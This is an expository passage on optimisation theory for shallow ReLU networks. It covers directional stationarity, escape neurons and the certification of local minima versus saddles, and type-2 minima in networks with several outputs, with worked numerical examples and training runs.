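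The loss of a shallow network has more structure than this function. It is smooth in the output weights. It is also smooth in the length of each input weight vector, because changing the length never changes which examples the neuron is active on. Kinks appear only when the vector turns, so Wu and colleagues split any small change of $w_i$ into two parts. The radial part points along $u_i=w_i/\|w_i\|$ and changes the length. The tangential part points along a unit vector $v$ at right angles to $w_i$ and turns it. With two inputs, there are only two tangential directions, clockwise and anticlockwise, but with three or more there are infinitely many. If $w_i$ is zero, every direction counts as tangential.

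### The three derivatives

Let $e_{kj}$ be the error of output $j$ on example $k$, and let $h_{ji}$ be the weight from neuron $i$ to output $j$. For each neuron and output, define

$$d_{ji}=\sum_{k:\,w_i\cdot x_k>0}e_{kj}\,x_k.$$

This is the sum of the inputs on which the neuron is active, each multiplied by its error. With one output it is the $d_i$ of the previous section. For a turn in the direction $v$, define $d^{v}_{ji}$ in the same way, but use the examples on which the neuron is active just after it starts to turn. The two sums can differ only through examples at right angles to $w_i$. The derivatives are then

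$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{ji}}=w_i\cdot d_{ji},\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}=\sum_j h_{ji}\,d_{ji}\cdot u_i,\qquad
\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\sum_j h_{ji}\,d^{v}_{ji}\cdot v,$$

where $r_i$ measures the radial change and $s_i\ge0$ the turn in direction $v$.

All three formulas come from adding up, over the examples, how a small change in a weight affects the loss. When the change alters output $j$ on example $k$, the loss changes by $e_{kj}$ times that amount. Increasing $h_{ji}$ changes the output by $\max(0,w_i\cdot x_k)$ per unit. Lengthening $w_i$ changes it by $h_{ji}\max(0,u_i\cdot x_k)$ per unit of length. Turning $w_i$ changes it by $h_{ji}\,(v\cdot x_k)$ on the examples where the neuron is active after the turn begins, and by nothing on the others.

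The weights are at a stationary point exactly when three conditions hold:

- the derivative for every output weight is zero;
- the radial derivative of every neuron is zero;
- the tangential derivative of every neuron is zero or positive in every tangential direction.

The radial condition follows from the first one, because $u_i$ is $w_i$ divided by its length. The conditions also cover all combined changes, because each kink involves the input weights of only one neuron, so the slope for a combined change is the sum of the slopes for its parts. That leaves all the tangential directions of each neuron, which an algorithm can check without trying them one by one.

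At the second plateau of the fifty-neuron run, for instance, the grown neurons point along $u=(-0.819,\,0.573)$, and the errors on the five examples are $-0.134$, $0.212$, $0.039$, $-0.196$ and $0.220$. These neurons are active on the first four examples, which gives $d=(-0.056,\,-0.079)$. This vector is perpendicular to $u$, so the output and radial derivatives are zero.

A clockwise turn activates the fifth example and adds $0.220\times(0.7,\,1)$ to the sum, which becomes $(0.098,\,0.141)$. The tangential derivative is then $0.17h$, where $h$ is the neuron's output weight. An anticlockwise turn leaves the sum unchanged, and the derivative is $0.10h$. Both derivatives are positive, as the third condition requires.

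At the stationary point, the neurons that have not yet grown have weights of exactly zero. All their derivatives are therefore zero, and the point meets every condition. It is still a saddle, because changing the input and output weights of one of these neurons together lowers the loss at second order. The theorem in the next section depends on neurons that allow this, which are called escape neurons.

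### A saddle that gradient descent never leaves

Wu and colleagues use the origin of $|x|+|y|$ as their example of a kinked minimum. With a fixed step size, gradient descent usually ends up oscillating around it, which they treat as having stopped.

A kinked saddle can look just the same. Their example is

$$f(x,y)=|x|+y\,|y|,$$

which equals $|x|+y^2$ for positive $y$ and $|x|-y^2$ for negative $y$. At the origin the slope is 1 in both directions along $x$ and 0 in both directions along $y$, so the origin is directionally stationary. It is not a minimum, because the function falls as $-y^2$ towards negative $y$.

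Suppose gradient descent starts at $x=10^{-6}$, $y=1$ with step size 0.1. Each step multiplies $y$ by 0.8, so $y$ approaches zero but never reaches the side where the function falls. Meanwhile $x$ jumps between $10^{-6}$ and about $-0.1$. The run never leaves the saddle at this or any other step size below 1/4.

Every start with positive $y$ leads to this outcome here, whereas at a smooth saddle such as $x^2-y^2$ only a set of starting points with zero volume does. So a plateau that never ends is weaker evidence of a minimum when the weights lie on a kink than when the loss is smooth.

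The perturbation test would not expose this saddle either, because the rise in $|x|$ hides the much smaller fall of $y^2$, as the kinks do on the second plateau. Continuing to train after the perturbation would expose it about half the time. If the perturbation makes $y$ even slightly negative, say $-10^{-10}$, each step multiplies $y$ by 1.2, and it passes $-1$ after about 130 steps.

This function is an illustration, not a network's loss. Its trap comes from the curvature along $y$, which switches from $2$ to $-2$ at zero.

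### An exception to the definition

Gradient descent can also converge to a point that is not directionally stationary. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function that equals $x^2$ for $x\le0$ and $-x$ for $x>0$. From a negative start with a step size below 1/4, $x$ shrinks by a constant factor at each step and approaches zero without crossing it. Zero is not directionally stationary because the slope to its right is $-1$.

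They show that such cases have probability zero for functions of one variable that consist of two polynomials joined at zero, with coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution. If such a function decreases away from zero on either side, gradient descent almost surely leaves a neighbourhood of zero within a fixed number of steps, however close to zero it comes. On $-|x|$ with step size 0.1, it leaves the interval from $-1$ to $1$ within eleven steps. Near a saddle there is no such limit, because gradient descent takes longer to leave the closer it comes. The exception requires a slope of exactly zero on the left, which random coefficients almost never produce.

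Slopes of exactly zero are common in ReLU networks because dead neurons have them. The single-neuron loss above is flat for all negative $w$. If gradient descent starts in this region, it stays at its starting point rather than moving towards the edge, and every point inside the region is directionally stationary.

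## Which theorem certifies a local minimum in a shallow ReLU network?

At a stationary point, no direction lowers the loss at first order, so any descent must change a neuron's input and output weights together. Wu and colleagues found a condition on individual neurons that rules out such a descent. A neuron that violates this condition is called an escape neuron.

### Escape neurons

When neuron $i$ turns in a tangential direction $v$, the slope of the loss is $\sum_j h_{ji}\,(d^{v}_{ji}\cdot v)$, with one term for each output $j$. At a stationary point, neuron $i$ is an escape neuron if it has a tangential direction $v$ in which

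$$\sum_j h_{ji}\,(d^{v}_{ji}\cdot v)=0\qquad\text{although}\qquad d^{v}_{j'i}\cdot v\neq0\ \text{ for at least one output } j'.$$

The total slope is zero, but at least one of the numbers used to compute it is not. By the theorem, a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum, for any number of outputs. If the network has one output, the converse also holds, so a stationary point with an escape neuron is never a local minimum. With several outputs, the converse can fail (see the next section).

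With one output, the slope is the product $h_i\,(d^v_i\cdot v)$. If this product is zero but $d^v_i\cdot v$ is not, then $h_i$ must be zero, so only neurons with an output weight of exactly zero need checking. Turning such a neuron alone does not change the loss, so it is an escape neuron unless $d^v_i\cdot v$ is zero for every tangential direction $v$. A dead neuron that receives a negative input from every example stays inactive after a small turn, so its $d^v_i$ is zero and it is not an escape neuron.

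The theorem assumes the squared loss and one hidden layer. It covers every activation function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero and have different slopes. This includes the leaky ReLU, which has no dead neurons because its slope is small but positive for negative inputs.

### Examples with one neuron

For a network with one neuron and one training example, $x=(1,0)$ with target 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(h\max(0,w_1)-1)^2$, so the second input weight has no effect on it.

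If all weights are zero, the output is 0, the error is $-1$ and the loss is $\tfrac12$. Every direction counts as tangential for a zero input weight vector. Moving in the direction $v=(1,0)$ activates the neuron, so $d^v=(-1,0)$ and $d^v\cdot v=-1$. The slope is still zero because the output weight is zero, which makes this an escape neuron. Setting $h=a$ and $w=(b,0)$ for small positive $a$ and $b$ lowers the loss to $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. Changing only $h$ or only $w$ would leave it at $\tfrac12$.

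Now let $w=(-1,0)$ and keep $h=0$. The output, error and loss are the same as before, but the neuron is dead. Its tangential directions are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and neither activates it, so the theorem certifies a local minimum. We can also confirm this directly. The output cannot change until $w_1$ rises from $-1$ to above 0, so every point within distance 1 has a loss of exactly $\tfrac12$. The minimum is spurious, since $w=(1,0)$ with $h=1$ fits the example perfectly.

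The point $w=(0,1)$, $h=0$ is a less obvious saddle. The input weight vector has length 1 but is orthogonal to the example, so any slight turn towards $(1,0)$ activates the neuron, and $d^v\cdot v$ is again $-1$. An escape neuron with one output must have a zero output weight, but its input weights can be large.

Training can get stuck even when the network has an escape neuron. Suppose we train this network from tiny normally distributed weights with very small steps. With probability $\tfrac12$, $w_1$ starts negative and the neuron is dead from the beginning. With probability $\tfrac18$, $w_1$ starts positive but $h$ is negative and larger in magnitude. Then $w_1$ falls to zero before $h$ turns positive, and the neuron dies. The network reaches the perfect fit only in the remaining $\tfrac38$ of cases.

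### Why a point without escape neurons is a local minimum

The proof starts from a stationary point and moves away from it in a fixed direction. Each output weight changes by $t\,\delta h_{ji}$ and each input weight vector by $t\,\delta w_i$, where $t$ is a small positive number. If the move is short enough, no neuron crosses a kink on the way. Output $j$ on example $k$ then changes by exactly $tA_{kj}+t^2B_{kj}$, where

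$$A_{kj}=\sum_i\big[\delta h_{ji}\,\rho(w_i\cdot x_k)+h_{ji}\,z_{ik}\big],\qquad B_{kj}=\sum_i\delta h_{ji}\,z_{ik}.$$

Here $z_{ik}$ equals $\delta w_i\cdot x_k$ if neuron $i$ is active on example $k$ just after the move begins, and zero otherwise. $A$ contains the effects of changing one weight at a time, and $B$ the effect of changing a neuron's input and output weights together. Yun and colleagues split the output in the same way. Putting the change into the squared loss gives a polynomial of degree four in $t$:

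$$L(t)-L(0)=t\sum eA+t^2\Big(\sum eB+\tfrac12\sum A^2\Big)+t^3\sum AB+\tfrac12t^4\sum B^2,$$

where each sum runs over all examples and outputs. The proof takes the four terms in turn.

At a stationary point, the first-order term $\sum eA$ is never negative. If it is positive, the loss rises for small $t$, so only the directions where it is zero remain to be checked. In those directions every neuron's tangential slope is zero, because the slopes add up to zero and none is negative.

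At second order, the term $\sum eB$ can be negative only if there are escape neurons. It sums, over neurons and outputs, the change $\delta h_{ji}$ times the effect of moving $w_i$. Lengthening $w_i$ contributes nothing, because $w_i\cdot d_{ji}=0$ at a stationary point. Turning it contributes $\delta h_{ji}\,\delta s_i\,(d^v_{ji}\cdot v)$, where $\delta s_i$ is the size of the turn. The neuron's total slope in this direction is zero, so without escape neurons every $d^v_{ji}\cdot v$ is zero too. That leaves only $\tfrac12\sum A^2$, which is never negative.

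Wu and colleagues write this step with matrices. For each output $j$ they build a matrix $V_j$ with one row per example and one column per weight change. Its entries are the rates at which output $j$ responds on each example. The Hessian for the chosen direction is then

$$H=\sum_jV_j^{\top}V_j.$$

Each $V_j^\top V_j$ is a Gram matrix, a table of the dot products between the columns of $V_j$. For any vector $\Delta$, $\Delta^\top V_j^\top V_j\Delta=\|V_j\Delta\|^2\ge0$, so a sum of Gram matrices has no negative eigenvalues. With one output, there is only one $V_j$, and it has one row per example, so its Gram matrix has at most as many positive eigenvalues as there are examples.

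**Third order.** If $\tfrac12\sum A^2$ is positive, the loss rises. If it is zero, every $A_{kj}$ is zero, and $\sum AB$ vanishes with them.

The only remaining term in the polynomial is the fourth-order one, $\tfrac12t^4\sum B^2$, which is never negative. The loss therefore cannot fall along any straight line from the point.

Without escape neurons, the last three terms also combine into a single square, so in every direction with zero slope the loss rises by $\tfrac12\sum(tA+t^2B)^2$, half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs.

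### Why second-order information is not enough

The second-order step rules out negative curvature but doesn't determine what happens along directions of zero curvature. Yun and colleagues give second-order conditions that prove a local minimum, but these require the loss to curve strictly upwards in every direction of zero slope. This requirement fails here because the network's weights can be rescaled without changing the loss.

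For example, the one-neuron solution $w=(1,0)$, $h=1$ has zero loss. If we raise $w_1$ by $t$ and lower $h$ by $t$, the output becomes $(1+t)(1-t)=1-t^2$, and the loss rises to $\tfrac12t^4$. The second- and third-order terms are zero, so the rise appears only at fourth order. This direction is tangent to the curve along which rescaling keeps the loss constant, and the loss rises because the straight line leaves that curve.

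### From straight lines to a neighbourhood

For a general function, checking every straight line would still leave a gap. Consider

$$f(x,y)=(y-x^2)(y-2x^2),$$

an upside-down version of a classic counterexample by Giuseppe Peano. Along every straight line through the origin, $f$ rises at first in both directions. But on the curve $y=1.5x^2$ it equals $-\tfrac14x^4$, so the origin is not a local minimum.

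The losses of shallow ReLU networks do not behave like this, and a short calculation shows why for one output. It uses the function introduced earlier for dead neurons,

$$F(w)=\sum_ke_k\max(0,w\cdot x_k),$$

with the errors at the stationary point. Let the weights move to any nearby values $w_i'$ and $h_i'$, by any route, and let $\hat y_k'$ be the new outputs. Since $F(w_i)=w_i\cdot d_i=0$ for every neuron, the loss changes by exactly

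$$L'-L=\sum_ih_i'\,F(w_i')+\tfrac12\sum_k(\hat y_k'-\hat y_k)^2.$$

The squares are never negative. If $h_i$ is not zero, stationarity means that $h_iF(w_i')\ge0$ for all $w_i'$ near $w_i$, so $h_i'F(w_i')\ge0$ as long as $h_i'$ has the same sign as $h_i$. If $h_i$ is zero and the neuron is not an escape neuron, $F$ is zero everywhere near $w_i$. So no nearby point has lower loss.

This also gives a minimum size for the neighbourhood. The loss cannot fall below its value at the stationary point until some non-zero output weight changes sign or some neuron crosses a kink it was not already on. For the dead neuron at $(-1,0)$, that kink is at distance 1.

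With several outputs, kinks divide the neighborhood of each $w_i$ into finitely many wedges. Within a wedge, the total slope and each $d^v_{ji}\cdot v$ are linear in $v$, the direction in which $w_i$ turns. Without escape neurons, every $d^v_{ji}\cdot v$ is zero wherever the total slope is zero, so each is at most a fixed multiple of that slope in size. Small enough changes in the output weights therefore cannot make an upward slope downward.

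### With one output, an escape neuron always gives a descent

Suppose a stationary point has an escape neuron $i$ and the network has one output. The neuron's output weight is zero, and $d^v_i\cdot v$ is not zero for some tangential direction $v$. Change the output weight by a small amount $a$, with the opposite sign to $d^v_i\cdot v$, and turn the input weights by $b$ in the direction $v$. Wu and colleagues find that the second-order change is

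$$\|V\|^2a^2-2\,|d^v_i\cdot v|\,ab,$$

where $V$ lists the neuron's results $\rho(w_i\cdot x_k)$ on the examples. The loss itself changes by half of this expression, because a Taylor expansion multiplies second derivatives by $\tfrac12$. The change is negative as soon as

$$b>\frac{\|V\|^2}{2\,|d^v_i\cdot v|}\,a.$$

The positive term is the increase in loss from switching on a neuron that does not yet point in a useful direction, and the negative term is the decrease from turning it. For the all-zero neuron, $V$ is zero, so the positive term is zero and any positive $a$ and $b$ lower the loss.

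An example with two training points shows why $b$ must be large enough. Let $x_1=(1,1)$ have target 1 and $x_2=(1,-1)$ have target $-1$, and put a single neuron at $w=(1,0)$, $h=0$. Both outputs are zero, the errors are $-1$ and $1$, and the loss is 1. The neuron is active on both examples, but their effects cancel when only $h$ changes, so the point is stationary. Moving to $h=a$ and $w=(1,b)$ with $b$ below 1 changes the loss to

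$$1-2ab+a^2(1+b^2).$$

The loss rises to about 1.004 with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.03$, but falls to about 0.990 with $a=b=0.1$. A random perturbation can therefore move an escape neuron and still raise the loss.

In matrix terms, the Hessian for this output weight and this turn is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\|V\|^2 & d^v_i\cdot v\\ d^v_i\cdot v & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is $-(d^v_i\cdot v)^2$, so one of its two eigenvalues must be negative. A Gram matrix could never have this form.

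So at every saddle of a network with one output, the loss falls in proportion to the square of the distance along some direction. Wu and colleagues compare these points to strict saddles, which are smooth saddles whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. Gradient descent almost always leaves strict saddles, but it can get trapped at a saddle on a kink. For example, it can get trapped at the origin of $|x|+y\,|y|$, even though this function also falls quadratically from there.

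### Small living neurons

To apply the theorem to the fifty-neuron run, Wu and colleagues combine it with the conserved quantity $\|w_i\|^2-h_i^2$. Every saddle of this network has an escape neuron, so near a saddle the run must have a neuron whose output weight is close to zero. The conserved quantity is almost zero for every neuron, so its input weights must also be close to zero. The neuron cannot be dead, since dead neurons are not escape neurons. Wu and colleagues call a neuron that is small but not dead a small living neuron.

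On the first plateau, both groups of neurons that later grew were small and living, and on the second plateau one of them still was. On the last plateau no small living neurons were left, so if the run was approaching a stationary point, that point was a local minimum.

The formal version covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, started from a fixed pattern of weights multiplied by a scale $\sigma$. If, as $\sigma$ goes to zero, the path comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point that is not a minimum, then at least one neuron at that point has all its weights equal to zero. Saddles such as $w=(0,1)$, $h=0$ exist, but the conserved quantity is 1 there, so runs from tiny weights stay away from them.

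In *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Kumar and Haupt (2024) studied saddles at which one group of weights is large and all the others are exactly zero. They proved, under some technical conditions, that gradient flow starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights either settle on directions determined by the remaining errors or shrink further towards zero. They chose this kind of saddle because it had appeared in earlier studies, and they left open whether training also approaches other kinds. Wu and colleagues answered this for shallow ReLU networks with one output, showing that gradient flow from vanishing starting weights can approach only saddles at which some neurons have zero weights.

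The pattern also appears in deeper networks, which the theorem does not cover. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes training a ReLU network with three layers of weights, starting near a saddle where the last nine neurons of each hidden layer had zero incoming and outgoing weights. The loss hardly changed while those weights stayed small.

Two further runs by Wu and colleagues are consistent with this account. In one, a network of fifty neurons was trained on seven examples with three inputs each. The run left four saddles, each time as at least one group of small living neurons grew, and ended at zero loss. Two groups grew together on leaving the first saddle. The other run repeated the five-example problem with starting weights 175 times larger. The plateaus were much less flat, but the loss still began to fall faster whenever a group of small neurons grew, at about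 steps 14,000, 66,000, 144,000 and 280,000. The network ended with four corners instead of two and fitted all five examples.

Escape can work differently in other problems. The two neurons that Li and colleagues studied leave their saddle by moving apart, although neither is small by then. The difference comes from the data. With a finite training set, suppose two neurons share a direction and no example lies on their kink. If they turn slightly in opposite directions so that their effects cancel, every example stays on the same side of both neurons, so the outputs and the loss don't change. If the loss averages over a continuous range of inputs, some inputs always lie between their kinks, and the contribution of those inputs can lower the loss at second order.

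### The theorem needs an exact point

An escape neuron is defined by one number being zero and another being nonzero. Computed weights are only approximately stationary, so neither condition can be checked exactly. A computed slope of $10^{-7}$ could be a true zero with some error or a small nonzero slope. On the last plateau, the run's neurons are either large or thousands of times smaller, which removes part of this difficulty.

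With only five examples, we can also work out the exact point the run should be approaching. The first group remains orthogonal to the example $(0.7,1)$. According to the training equations, the second group, whose output weights are negative, should turn until it is orthogonal to $(-1,1)$. The two groups together then produce a straight line over the five examples, which training adjusts to the least-squares fit, about $0.023-0.150x$. The loss at this point is 0.0697, compared with 0.0755 on the second plateau.

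At this point the errors sum to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by $x$. Any neuron active on all five examples therefore has $d=0$. Turning a neuron of either group so that it is active on all five examples gives a slope of zero, and $d^v\cdot v$ is also zero. Turning it the other way raises the loss, with a slope of about $0.17h$ for the first group and $0.15|h|$ for the second. The slopes for the dead neurons are all zero. The point is stationary and has no escape neurons, so the theorem certifies it as a local minimum. The minimum is spurious, because the run with larger starting weights fitted the same examples perfectly.

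The certificate depends on the exact weights of the dead neurons. Setting the weights of one dead neuron to zero leaves the loss unchanged and the point stationary, but turns that neuron into an escape neuron and the point into a saddle. Every run with a positive starting scale $\sigma$ ends at a minimum, but the weights of the dead neurons go to zero as $\sigma$ does, so the limiting point is this kind of saddle.

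The theorem also does not show that a stationary point exists near the computed weights. If the loss keeps falling while some weights grow without limit, there is no such point. Proving that one exists takes a separate argument. For example, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a computer-checked certificate that a small box of weights contains exactly one minimum. This method works only if the loss curves upwards in every direction throughout the box, so in a ReLU network with free input and output weights, the rescaling freedom and other flat directions must first be removed.

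## What changes when the network has several outputs?

Most networks in practice have several outputs, since classifiers usually have one per class. For these networks, the theorem on escape neurons holds in only one direction. A stationary point without escape neurons is still a local minimum, but one with an escape neuron can be either a local minimum or a saddle. Wu and colleagues call local minima without escape neurons type-1 and those with at least one escape neuron type-2. Networks with one output have no type-2 minima.

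### How slopes cancel

When a neuron turns in the tangential direction $v$, output $j$ contributes $s_j=d^v_j\cdot v$ to the slope, before weighting by the neuron's output weight $h_j$. The total slope, $\sum_j h_js_j$, is the dot product of the vector of output weights and the vector of contributions. With two or more outputs, it is zero whenever these vectors are at right angles, even if neither is small.

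For example, take the training examples $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ with targets $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$, and one neuron with $w=(1,0)$ and output weights $(2,2)$. The network outputs $(2,2)$ on both examples. The errors on output 1 are $-1$ and $1$, so $d_1=(0,-2)$. The errors on output 2 are $1$ and $-1$, so $d_2=(0,2)$. Turning the neuron towards $(0,1)$ gives $s=(-2,2)$, and the total slope is $2\cdot(-2)+2\cdot2=0$. The turn therefore lowers the loss on output 1 at the same rate as it raises the loss on output 2. This neuron is an escape neuron with large weights.

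Having several outputs breaks the argument that a run from tiny weights must have a small living neuron whenever it is near a saddle. Gradient flow now conserves $\|w_i\|^2-\sum_jh_{ji}^2$, so $w_i$ and the neuron's vector of output weights grow to about the same length. But an escape neuron no longer needs a zero output weight, so neither vector has to be short near a saddle.

An escape neuron whose output weights are all zero still makes the point a saddle. For a direction $v$ and an output $j$ with $s_j\neq0$, we can change only $h_j$ and the direction of $w$. The other output weights stay at zero, so the other outputs don't change, and the loss can fall exactly as in a network with one output. This includes every neuron whose weights are all zero, as long as the network still makes an error on some non-zero input. At a type-2 minimum, each escape neuron must therefore have at least one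 non-zero output weight.

### A type-2 local minimum

Wu and colleagues argue that type-2 minima "should be rare if exist". They argue this from the Hessian, which is a sum of one matrix per output. An escape neuron adds non-zero terms $s_j$ to the entries that link its output weights to the rotation of its input weights. These terms can give the matrix for a single output a negative eigenvalue, but the sum may still have none. Wu and colleagues consider this relatively unlikely. Even when it happens, their proof does not cover the third-order terms, because that step assumes there are no escape neurons. They leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

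A small calculation shows that type-2 minima exist. The examples are still $x_1=(1,1)$ and $x_2=(1,-1)$, but the targets are now $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and the neuron has $w=(1,0)$ and output weights $h=(2,0)$. This is the previous problem with the two outputs rotated by 45 degrees and scaled down to simplify the numbers. The network outputs $(2,0)$ on both examples. Output 1 is exactly right, so $d_1=0$. Output 2 has errors $-1$ and $1$, so $d_2=(0,-2)$. The total slope for a turn towards $(0,1)$ is $2\cdot0+0\cdot(-2)=0$, while $s_2=-2$, so the neuron is again an escape neuron. The loss is 1.

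To show that no nearby point has lower loss, write $wh^\top$ for the table whose entry in row $a$ and column $j$ is $w_ah_j$. As long as the neuron is active on both examples, its outputs are the sum of the two rows on $x_1$ and their difference on $x_2$. The targets come from the table

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

in the same way. Adding up the squared errors gives

$$L=\|wh^\top-D\|^2,$$

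the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. The table $wh^\top$ has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, while $D$ has rank two. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared distance from $D$ to the nearest table of rank one is the square of the smaller singular value of $D$, which is 1.

In this case, let $n$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $h$. Then $wh^\top n=0$, so the matrix $wh^\top-D$ maps $n$ to $-(2n_1,n_2)$, whose squared length $4n_1^2+n_2^2$ is at least 1. The sum of a matrix's squared entries is at least the squared length of its product with any unit vector, so $L\ge1$. The starting point has a loss of exactly 1, so it is a local minimum.

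We can see how the neuron's non-zero output weight protects the minimum by moving to $w=(1,\eta)$ and $h=(2,\varepsilon)$. The loss becomes

$$1+\varepsilon^2-2\eta\varepsilon+4\eta^2+\eta^2\varepsilon^2=1+(\varepsilon-\eta)^2+3\eta^2+\eta^2\varepsilon^2.$$

The term $-2\eta\varepsilon$ is the gain from fitting output 2. The term $4\eta^2$ is the damage that the turn does to output 1, and a one-output network has no such term because its escape neurons have a zero output weight. In the Hessian for $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$, the two outputs contribute

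$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix for output 2 has a negative eigenvalue of about $-1.2$, but the sum has eigenvalues of about 1.4 and 8.6.

An escape neuron can also make the same kind of point a saddle. If the targets are $(\tfrac12,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,-1)$ and the output weights are $(\tfrac12,0)$, the term $4\eta^2$ shrinks to $\tfrac14\eta^2$. The loss with $\varepsilon=\eta$ is then $1-\tfrac34\eta^2+\eta^4$, which falls as $\eta$ grows from zero. Here the neuron fits the weaker of the two patterns in the targets, and turning it towards the stronger one lowers the loss.

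The type-2 minimum still exists after a small change in the examples or targets. The two singular values of $D$ are different, so such a change moves the best rank-one fit only slightly. The neuron stays active on both examples, the rank-one limit still leaves an error, and the neuron is still an escape neuron.

The minimum also exists in wider networks. Added neurons with input weights $(-1,0)$ are inactive on both examples and do not change the loss near the minimum. With at least one added neuron, the minimum is spurious, because two neurons can fit both examples exactly. One has input weights $(0,1)$ and output weights $(2,1)$, and the other has input weights $(0,-1)$ and output weights $(2,-1)$.

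### How common are type-2 minima?

The rank-one limit also explains when a minimum is type-1. On the examples where it is active, neuron $i$ multiplies the input by the rank-one table $w_ih_i^\top$. If each table could take any values while every neuron kept its set of active examples, the slope of the loss in column $j$ of table $i$ would be $d_{ji}$. When no neuron is on a kink, a stationary point has no escape neurons exactly when all these $d_{ji}$ are zero. Because the loss is convex in the free tables, such a point already has the lowest loss they could achieve, so the rank-one limit does not raise the loss at a type-1 minimum away from kinks.

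With one output, each table has a single column, so its rank is at most one and the rank-one limit has no effect. With two or more outputs and plenty of training data, the limit usually matters. If there are enough examples to determine the best free tables uniquely, these tables are linear functions of the targets, and for almost every choice of targets they have rank two or more. No product $w_ih_i^\top$ can equal such a table, so any local minimum away from kinks with these active examples is type-2. A typical case is the best fit of a single neuron to a large data set with two outputs.

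Type-2 minima are therefore not rare in small networks with many examples. Wu and colleagues' condition is still correct there, but it certifies few minima. Their guess is more plausible for wide networks with few examples, for two reasons. The network can often exactly fit the examples on which its neurons are active, which makes every $d_{ji}$ zero. When it cannot, several neurons are often active on the same examples.

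That second situation rules out many type-2 minima. Suppose two neurons in a network with two outputs are active on exactly the same examples, and neither is on a kink. Then both have the same $d_1$ and $d_2$. If these are not both zero, we can choose a direction $v$ along a nonzero one. By the first stationarity condition, $v$ is at right angles to both input weight vectors. Both output weight vectors must be at right angles to $s=(d_1\cdot v,\,d_2\cdot v)$. In two dimensions, they therefore lie on the same line, so one is a multiple of the other.

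We can then turn the two neurons along $v$ by amounts whose effects on the outputs cancel exactly. The loss stays the same, but it now has a non-zero slope in the output weights of at least one neuron, so a small change in those weights lowers it. The turn can be as small as we like, so the original point is a saddle. A group of neurons with the same active examples can therefore be part of a type-2 minimum of a two-output network only if it has one member. With $q$ outputs, the same argument gives a limit of $q-1$ members.

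### Two copies turn the minimum into a saddle

We can see this in the example by replacing the neuron with two copies of half strength, both with $w=(1,0)$ and output weights $(1,0)$. The network's function and its loss of 1 are unchanged. Now turn the copies in opposite directions, to $(1,\eta)$ and $(1,-\eta)$, and change their output weights to $(1,\varepsilon)$ and $(1,-\varepsilon)$. The sum of their tables is

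$$\begin{pmatrix}1&\varepsilon\\\eta&\eta\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-\varepsilon\\-\eta&\eta\varepsilon\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\eta\varepsilon\end{pmatrix},$$

so the loss is

$$(1-2\eta\varepsilon)^2.$$

The loss falls as soon as $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both positive, so the point is a saddle. The two turns no longer harm output 1 because their effects there cancel, while their effects on output 2 add up. The loss reaches zero at $\eta=\varepsilon=1/\sqrt2$, where both copies are still active on both examples.

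Gradient descent takes this route if the copies start slightly different. Suppose $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ start at $10^{-6}$ and the step size is 0.01. Each step multiplies both by about 1.02, and the loss stays above 0.96 for about 580 steps. Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller adds about 350 steps. If the copies start exactly equal, they receive equal gradients and never separate.

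The two neurons in Li and colleagues' network also leave their saddle by moving apart, although the network has a single output. Li and colleagues proved that, under their condition on the targets, gradient flow from almost every starting point gets past the saddle and reaches a perfect solution. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) also uses a loss averaged over a continuous range of inputs. It shows that splitting a neuron at a non-global minimum turns the minimum into a saddle, except when the neuron is split in certain restricted ways.

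*Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* (Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019) contains the closest published result on type-2 minima for a finite training set. One of its theorems concerns a minimum of a ReLU network at which a neuron is not on any kink. The theorem uses the matrix $F$ whose columns are that neuron's vectors $d_j$. If $F$ is not zero, replacing the neuron with several copies that share its output weights produces a saddle.

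The minima in this theorem are exactly the type-2 minima whose escape neuron is away from kinks, though its paper doesn't use that term. Wu and colleagues proved that $F$ is always zero at a type-1 minimum, so the theorem does not apply there. They used this to explain why the theorem doesn't contradict their result that a type-1 minimum remains type-1 when copies of a neuron take positive shares of its output weights. The theorem assumes that a minimum with non-zero $F$ exists, and the rank-one example shows that one does. Fukumizu and colleagues have a similar theorem for smooth activation functions. One of its two conditions requires at least two outputs, because $F$ is always zero at a minimum of a network with one output.

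### A training run with two outputs

Wu and colleagues also trained fifty ReLU neurons on four examples with two inputs and two outputs:

| Example | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $(-0.3,\ 0.5)$ | $(0.6,\ -0.5)$ |
| $x_2$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(0.5,\ -1)$ |
| $x_3$ | $(-0.6,\ -1)$ | $(-0.4,\ 0.6)$ |
| $x_4$ | $(0.4,\ -0.4)$ | $(0.8,\ 0.2)$ |

The initial weights had a standard deviation of about $10^{-10}$. The run left three saddles and ended on a fourth plateau. Two groups of neurons produced the fit, one pointing upwards and active on $x_1$ and $x_2$, the other pointing downwards. The losses below can be calculated from the data.

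| Plateau | Loss | What the network fits | How the run left it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | nothing | the upward group grew |
| 2 | 0.63 | $x_1$ and $x_2$ approximately | the downward group grew |
| 3 | 0.37 | $x_3$ exactly, $x_1$ and $x_2$ approximately | the upward group split |
| 4 | 0.34 | $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ exactly | it did not leave |

Wu and colleagues identified an escape neuron at each saddle. Some of their printed vectors contain small errors, including two swapped coordinates and a missing minus sign, but correcting them doesn't change the conclusions.

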